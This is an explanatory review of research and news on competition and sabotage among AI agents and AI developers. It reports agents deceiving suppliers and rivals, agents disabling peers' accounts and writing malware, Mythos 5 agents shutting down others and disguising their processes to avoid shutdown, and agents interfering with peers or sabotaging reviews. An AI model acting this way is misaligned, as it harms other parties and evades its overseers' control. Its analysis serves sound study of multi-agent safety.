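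Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, interfered in none of 100 episodes run separately from the main experiment. Twenty of those episodes did not list the harmful action, so the models had little temptation to interfere in those. Each model played only ten episodes of the most tempting version of the security simulation, and ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a true interference rate as high as 26%. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognizing that it was in a test, and might behave differently elsewhere.

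The refusals are still striking, because Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 interfered in nine out of ten episodes in the same situation. When the newer models explained themselves, they mostly objected that interfering would be harmful or unfair, and few mentioned that the other agent's work was outside their assignment. In the terms of the theory, they behaved as if their moral objection to interfering outweighed the 50 points.

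Kanchi is the sole author of this preprint, and all the environments are simulated. The agents ran at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so the 52 episodes differ mainly in their starting conditions and provide less evidence than 52 independent decisions would. Blocking agents from acting on each other's resources stopped the interference, but an agent could still hold its peer back by exaggerating the urgency of its own incident.

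### Reviewers in rings

When only two agents compete, the saboteur gets the whole benefit of sabotage. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a scientific conference in which 50 agents wrote papers and reviewed each other's work for ten rounds. The conference accepted the top 27% of papers. Reviewers could give a rival's paper an honest score or a score two levels lower. They faced a 1% chance of an audit, which led to a two-round suspension. Ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five, whose members could also give each other the top score.

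A lone reviewer has little to gain from sabotage here because the benefit is diluted. If he pushes a paper below the cutoff, its place goes to one of many rejected papers, probably someone else's. A ring of five that values all its members' papers equally gains five times as much from the same act, at the same risk. Li and colleagues told ring members to maximize the ring's acceptances, then repeated the experiment but told them to count only their own. The table shows how often reviewers took an opportunity to sabotage.

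| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ring members | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, others | Qwen3.7-Flash, ring members | Qwen3.7-Flash, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members pursue the ring's success | 75% | 12% | 30% | 13% |
| Members pursue only their own | 39% | 12% | 26% | 15% |

The shared goal explains part of the difference between members and others, as the theory predicts. But members still sabotaged more than others when they no longer had a reason to. A simulated reviewer that simply calculated its own payoff instead sabotaged slightly less inside a ring than outside.

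Li and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to language models' bias towards their own group and hostility to others, which earlier research had found. The wording of the instructions could also have produced the difference, because they still told members that they belonged to an alliance and showed them their allies' papers. A model might have treated this as an instruction to help the alliance, whatever goal it was given. Putting agents in a group with a neutral label and no history of favours would help to separate these explanations.

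A second comparison excludes rings and tests how agents respond to incentives. Under one rule, authors with low scores could submit fewer papers in later rounds, so marking down a rival did lasting damage. In a larger simulation with calculating agents instead of language models, this rule raised sabotage from 10% of opportunities to 61%. Among the language models, DeepSeek's rate rose only from 12% to 20%, and Qwen's fell from 14% to 10% despite the stronger incentive to sabotage. The simulations differ in size, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

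The possibility of sabotage did not discourage DeepSeek agents acting as authors from submitting papers. They submitted nothing in 7% of their decisions when reviewers could sabotage and in 13% when reviewers couldn't. Perhaps sabotage lowered the score needed for acceptance, which made weaker papers seem worth submitting.

### Debates with one survivor

In both of these experiments, the instructions explicitly offered the harmful option. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead let the models decide how to compete. Four models proposed answers to the same question over several rounds. In the competitive version, their instructions described a zero-sum game with one winner and said that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another model then rated their answers for boasting, inflammatory language, aggressiveness and flattery, and Ma and colleagues combined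 these ratings into a score for "over-competition".

The score rose from 0.27 to 1.18 when the models wrote persuasive essays, but only from 0.07 to 0.19 when they answered questions that had a correct answer. The essays' factuality score fell from 0.50 to 0.26. Competition likewise distorted the vegetable packers' quality ratings more than their counts.

The score mostly measures behaviour other than sabotage. Boasting, which increased the most, is an attempt to raise one's own standing. Aggressiveness is aimed at rivals, but some criticism of a bad answer is useful in a debate. The behaviour closest to sabotage appeared when the models voted on whose proposal was worst. Some deliberately gave opponents bad reviews to protect themselves, and did so more in later rounds, when fewer opponents remained. Dilution could explain this, because the benefit of hurting one opponent is shared with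 fewer rivals. But by the later rounds the models also had more hostile text to imitate.

Ma and colleagues report that enlarging the group from four models to ten had no clear effect on over-competition, although the average score was 22 to 42% lower in the larger group, depending on the task. This drop is consistent with dilution, but the six added models included several of the least competitive ones, which could also explain it. Dilution also doesn't apply to boasting, which isn't aimed at a particular rival.

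The competitive instructions used dramatic language to offer a prize for winning and threaten elimination. The models may have responded to the incentive or imitated how characters in a story about such a contest would talk. Threatening to remove any model whose answers fell below an absolute standard could help separate these explanations, because it would keep the dramatic language but remove the reason to beat other models. Adding an impartial judge that commented on the answers reduced the essay score from 1.18 to 0.71, which suggests that the threat did not wholly determine how the models behaved.

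### Giving up points to hold back a peer

A model might also give up points to beat its peer, much as the French students paid to change the ranking. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose among four ways of allocating points to themselves and a peer. After its first choice, each model learned whether it was ahead or behind and could choose again. It could then revise once more after seeing the peer's supposed choice.

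In one version the options were:

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

A model maximizing only its points would choose A, while one maximizing only its lead would choose D. The two goals therefore conflict in this example, although Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe it as a version in which they coincide.

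The models differed widely. Llama 4 Maverick increasingly chose options that penalized its peer, even when they also hurt itself, whereas Mistral Small 3.2 kept making choices it described as fair. In one exchange, a Qwen model saw its opponent make an aggressive move and then gave up four points to lower that opponent's score. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this envious behaviour, though it looks at least as much like retaliation.

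Their measure also doesn't reliably distinguish envy from fairness. In another version, option A gave the model 5 points and its peer 7, while option B gave the model 4 and its peer 2. Mistral chose B and was counted as cooperative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 also chose B, but Ramamoorthy and colleagues suggest that these two models' ethical explanations may have masked a preference for staying ahead. People who dislike unequal outcomes might also prefer B, because both options leave a 2-point gap but B doesn't put them behind.

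Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure envy in people. One model described being outperformed as "infuriating". This is weak evidence about how the model would treat a rival, because a model can write what an envious person would say without acting that way. The researchers also warn that models may report emotions they do not have.

### Conflict without a ranking

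Agents may attack each other even if nobody ranks them. In one experiment, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked several agents to convert the same software into different programming languages, without telling them about each other. Within four hours, they were disabling each other's accounts, stopping each other's programs and writing self-replicating malware, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*.

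These agents had a reason to interfere regardless of relative standing, because one agent's progress undid another's. The experiment therefore shows what agents can do with shared access, but not what a ranking adds. The conflict didn't always escalate. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each* reports that many runs ended with one agent locking the others out, but in others the agents gave up, or recognized the misunderstanding, apologized and asked a human to intervene. ThaiCERT reports that newer models resolved the conflict themselves in 98% of cases, though it is unclear whether locking out an opponent counted as resolving it.

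Agents may also compete for something they all need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a faulty set-up in which Mythos 5 agents shut down others that shared their computing resources, and disguised their own processes so they wouldn't be shut down themselves. Here too, an agent could benefit from a rival's absence without being rewarded for the rival's failure.

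Markets create a similar incentive. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location and try to make as much money as possible. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Raising a rival's costs is sabotage in the economists' sense, and it is profitable because a weakened rival leaves more customers for everyone else.

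A later test pitted Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents agreed on minimum prices by email, but nothing enforced the agreements. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, and that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This fits the argument that promises of restraint are weak without enforcement. But undercutting a rival's price is not sabotage, and customers benefit when a cartel collapses. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, which cheats the supplier rather than a rival.

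The incentive doesn't always have this effect. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier models, and that the company found no instances of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in them. Opus 4.8 also made less money. This may be because some of the earlier models' profits came from such behaviour, or because Opus 4.8 is worse at running a business.

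### Incentives, wording or imitation

Language models don't receive the rewards described in their instructions, and none of the agents in Kanchi's or Li's experiments learned from the rewards they earned. An incentive therefore affects these agents only as text in the prompt. They may be working out what the stated payoffs imply, reacting to words such as "competition", or reproducing how people behave in similar situations.

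Kanchi's results fit the first explanation best, because the same action became far more common when it was rewarded, and the models often calculated the payoffs. The results would be more convincing if harm had also fallen when λ was lower or when interfering was penalized. A model that merely recognized a competitive situation would behave similarly at any positive λ, while one that weighed the payoffs would stop interfering once λ was low enough or the penalty was high enough.

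Some agents cause harm without gaining from it. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents chose content to post in online forums and competed for the readers' approval. The two that posted the most harmful content finished in the last two places, and nine of the ten would have scored higher if they had replaced their most harmful posts with their least harmful kind. The agents did not become more careful after their posts were removed. This isn't sabotage, because the posts did not target rivals, but it shows that agents can behave harmfully while competing even when the incentives discourage it.

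A game in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) is harder to interpret. Four agents collected apples and could freeze a neighbour for five steps. When two of them were able to collude secretly, the other two's average score fell from 5.54 to 0.32. The colluders' own scores did not rise, but their average lead grew from about 1 apple to more than 5. We can't tell from the scores whether the colluders wanted more apples or a bigger lead, and they may have expected to collect more apples than they did.

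Imitation of people doesn't explain everything either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models in a game where each player can contribute to a shared pot and then pay to penalize others, and found that the models punished different targets from those people choose. In the models that did this most, the pattern was present from the first round, before they had anything to retaliate for. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "punishment" did not account for the pattern. People in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, by contrast, did less harm when the instructions called it sabotage, at least when they had no prize to win. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of that wording on language models competing for a relative reward.

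Training could matter more than instructions, because it changes the model to favor behavior that earned a reward. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites an experiment by El and Zou (2025) in which models trained to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also became more harmful in other ways. The paper also describes agents that rewrote their own instructions while bidding for contracts, and won more contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. Neither result concerns harm to a rival's work. A proper test of the theory would train some agents on relative rewards and others on independent ones, then give both groups the same opportunities to interfere with other agents' work, without listing interference as an option.

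Evidence of this kind is scarce partly because developers mostly test models one at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that current evaluations don't measure how models tend to behave in groups. Most of the experiments here involve two to ten agents, so they provide little evidence about dilution. Hardly any let an agent choose between a strong rival and a weak one.

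## AI developers competing for rank

The companies that build AI models also compete for rank, and much of the ranking is public. On LM Arena, one of the best-known leaderboards, users compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

Customers favour highly rated models, though not only the top one. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched Arena ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Models rated within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic. At a gap of 150 points, users prefer the leader about 70% of the time, so a model can trail noticeably and still find customers. The traffic also became less concentrated between January 2025 and August 2026. But OpenRouter's users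 have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so other customers may be more loyal to one developer.

Investors and staff may also reward rank, since both want to back a winner, but there is less evidence about them. The sums at stake are large. In June 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to pay $60 billion for the company behind Cursor, a coding tool. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

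### What the theory predicts

If first place is worth far more than second, developers are likely to direct most of their sabotage at the leader. When there are only a few serious contenders, a developer that harms a rival shares the benefit with few others. That sharing is therefore unlikely to deter sabotage much, and developers are likely to do more harm as the stakes rise.

A developer that cares about its score, and not about coming first, has different incentives. In the model by Raman and colleagues, each developer invests in capabilities such as maths and coding to maximize

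average win rate against other developers − cost of investment

Developers in this model can improve only their own capabilities, and the following extension to sabotage is original to this reference. If a developer could slightly lower one rival's rating, its win rate against that rival would rise in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its current chance of beating the rival. This product is 0.25 for a rival with the same rating and 0.18 for one rated 200 points higher or lower. The best target is therefore the rival closest in rating, whether or not that rival leads. Among equally strong developers, dilution lowers the value of harming one rival relative to improving one's own model by as much as it does in a tournament.

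The top of the leaderboard has also become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Closer ratings make a given amount of harm more valuable, but additional contenders reduce the benefit, so it isn't clear whether sabotage should have become more or less common.

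The ratings show developers improving where they are weak. For each extra 10 points by which a developer had trailed the best rival in a category, its new model improved by about 4.8 points more. Measurement noise could produce some of this pattern, but Raman and colleagues found that it did not explain all of it. Such improvement is productive effort, but the ratings can't show whether the same developers were also harming each other.

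### Telling sabotage from ordinary competition

Companies often complain about their competitors, and almost anything a successful developer does will hurt somebody. Three questions help to identify the cases that resemble sabotage:

- Did the act lower a rival's standing other than through a better product?
- Would security, a contract or the law have been reason enough to do it anyway?
- Does the evidence go beyond the rival's complaint?

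A convincing case needs a yes to the first and third questions and a no to the second. That standard is hard to meet, because a company can have a legitimate reason for an action and also welcome the damage it causes, so a developer is not proved innocent when the case against it falls short.

### Withdrawn access to models

Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several developers. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI proposed to end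 Cursor's access on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, and to withhold new models until then.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users would still have been able to connect to OpenAI's models through their own accounts.

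The withdrawal would have made Cursor less useful without improving Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. It would also have cost OpenAI some revenue, so it resembles sabotage more than an ordinary refusal to help does. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says model access has become a competitive tool and argues that the decision strengthened Codex. However, this is an analyst's inference from who stood to benefit, and OpenAI had another plausible reason to withdraw. Its contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and according to OpenAI, the new owner's AI company had already broken OpenAI's terms.

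Later events fit OpenAI's explanation fairly well. OpenAI let access continue past the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would also get OpenAI's more capable Astra models. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to weaken Cursor, it would have had little reason to offer it better models. But OpenAI may also have used the threat to cut access to get a better deal, and neither side disclosed the financial terms.

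Anthropic also stood to gain from the dispute. Its Claude models already handled a large share of Cursor's usage, and it responded by promising more computing support for Claude on Cursor, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. Anthropic's gain would therefore have diluted any benefit to OpenAI from weakening Cursor.

Anthropic had made similar decisions in 2025. In June, it cut most of the direct access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, at a few days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. The first explanation is about who the rival was rather than what it had done, so this case looks more like sabotage than OpenAI's decision on Cursor does. The shortage could have been reason enough, but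 Anthropic restored access after a different company bought Windsurf, so the expected buyer probably mattered.

In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating competitors' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, so OpenAI could still compare its models with Claude but could no longer use Claude for other work. A breach of terms would be reason enough to withdraw access, but the public evidence of a breach was mostly Anthropic's own statement.

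### Accusations of copying

Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. They often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

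OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September 2026. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract the reasoning its models produce before answering, which OpenAI hides from users. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) names Moonshot as the accused company. In November, OpenAI also attributed some attempts to DeepSeek, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

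Even if these accusations are true, distillation is not sabotage. Like doping, it raises the copier's performance without lowering the original model's. The original developer may lose customers to a better or cheaper product. Using fraudulent accounts is dishonest, but it doesn't make the original model perform worse.

An accusation of unauthorized copying can harm the company it names. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over covert distillation that amounted to theft. The accusers could therefore benefit from a false or exaggerated charge. But they also have a reason to stop unauthorized copying regardless of the effect on their rivals' reputations. And a true accusation gives customers and officials useful information, just as a true attack on a candidate can inform voters.

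Some evidence doesn't come from the accusers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that companies and universities widely used American models' outputs for training. In one case, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples for a model made by Alibaba, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. These documents establish that the practice is common, but they don't confirm the account numbers or the specific campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described.

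Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft. Sources in China's AI industry attribute its progress partly to better algorithms and model designs. If OpenAI's account of Musk's testimony is accurate, American developers have copied too.

Calling distillation "theft" overstates the accusers' legal position. Tiwari (2026) argues in *Learning or Extraction?* that distillation is not obviously illegal in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, so it usually doesn't protect a model's answers. Trade secret law is a poor fit because anyone can buy the answers, although one court found that using a bot to collect a huge number of public insurance quotes could be improper. A contract binds the customer who signed it, but not necessarily a company that gets the answers from someone else.

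Anthropic and OpenAI also cite safety, saying that copied models may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an experiment on how abilities useful for cyberattacks pass from one model to another. The results, as described by OKDIARIO, are mixed. A model trained on the hidden reasoning usually did better at first than one trained on what users can see. After further training, it was ahead only with the most computing power tested, and behind with less. The concern is reasonable, but these results give limited support to the claim that hiding the reasoning prevents the harm, and they come from a company that benefits commercially from hiding it.

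### Lawsuits, advertising and politics

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. Even a failed lawsuit can harm a rival by taking up managers' time and worrying investors, and this one, with $150 billion at stake, could have done a lot of damage. A federal jury rejected the case in 2026 because Musk had sued too late, which does not settle whether his complaint had merit. He has said he will appeal. Musk had helped to fund OpenAI, so he might have sued even if he had not owned a competitor, and it is impossible to tell from the public evidence how much of his motive was rivalry and how much was a founder's grievance.

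Advertising that names a competitor is easier to judge when customers can check the claims. xAI's launch of Grok 4.5 in July 2026 included a chart in which it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Musk called Grok 4.5 an "Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). These claims mainly promoted xAI's own product, and anyone with access to both models could test them. Musk's description of Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors is closer to an attack, because it implies that the competitors are less honest and is much harder to check.

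A developer's political spending could harm rivals through the rules it helps to pass. If a safety rule cost the developer $10 million and a rival $30 million, the developer would gain on the rival despite the expense. But a developer that thought the rule necessary would also support it, so the spending alone is weak evidence of a wish to harm rivals. The evidence would be stronger if the developer opposed an equally protective rule whose costs fell mainly on itself.

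### Gaming the leaderboard

A developer can climb a leaderboard dishonestly without changing its rivals' scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticized Arena for letting some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The study found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

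Suppose 27 versions are equally good and luck typically moves each one's rating by about 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. Publishing only that rating could push an honest competitor down a place, but the competitor's own rating would still be accurate, so selective publication is closer to doping than to sabotage.

When voters compare two models, a vote for one counts against the other, so a dishonest voter can raise a favourite and lower its opponent at once. If the comparison is between a rival and some third model, a vote against the rival also helps the third model's developer, so the developer behind the false vote shares the benefit. Raman and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate leaderboards by rigging votes. That research does not show that any developer has done so.

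### Racing and safety

Many people worry more that developers will neglect safety to get ahead than that they will harm each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this with 338 people recruited online, who were paired to play companies in a race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

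Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe. They split the prize and earn 59 points each, including 1 point per round. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, she finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, she has only a 10% chance of losing everything, so her expected score is about 99 points. This helps explain why people often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was high.

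Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after an opponent had done so. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80%.

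The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further behind were estimated to be less likely to choose Unsafe again. Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. A version in which people developed the technology alone would help to measure that.

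In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83% |

Strategies differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people varied widely at every level of risk. Telling models to play a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

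It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The models in the table may do better, but the study did not give them the same test. In races with three to five players, Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as the number of players increased. Larger races also had different payoffs, so the comparison does not test whether more competitors make developers more reckless. A model's choices when playing a company are also weak evidence of what the company itself would do.

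Neglecting safety is not sabotage, because it speeds up the developer that does it and leaves its rivals' products unchanged. An Unsafe choice in the game lowered the other player's score by 0.4 points a round, but it didn't set that player back in the race. Neglecting safety is a form of risk-taking, and Nalebuff and Stiglitz showed that tournaments encourage risk-taking. It may do far more harm than sabotage if the public bears the risk, but it needs different remedies, because a penalty for harming competitors would not deter a developer that neglects safety only in its own model.

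### Rivals who supply each other

Developers also help each other when it is profitable. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Reflection, a start-up that develops open models, for $150 million a month. Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*, notes that SpaceX had already made similar deals with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX could instead try to hold back other developers by refusing to rent them the computing power they need to train models.

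Dilution could be part of the reason. If SpaceX turned Reflection away, it would lose the rent, while every other developer would share the benefit of a weaker competitor. Reflection might also find the capacity elsewhere, and SpaceX would then have lost the rent without weakening a competitor. Similarly, Anthropic still supports Claude in Cursor, even though SpaceX now owns the tool and competes with Anthropic's models.

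These deals are good evidence against the idea that developers harm their rivals whenever they can. They don't show that the companies would hold back if the stakes were higher or there were fewer competitors. Renting from a competitor also gives that competitor a new way to harm the renter. Either SpaceX or Reflection can end their agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months.
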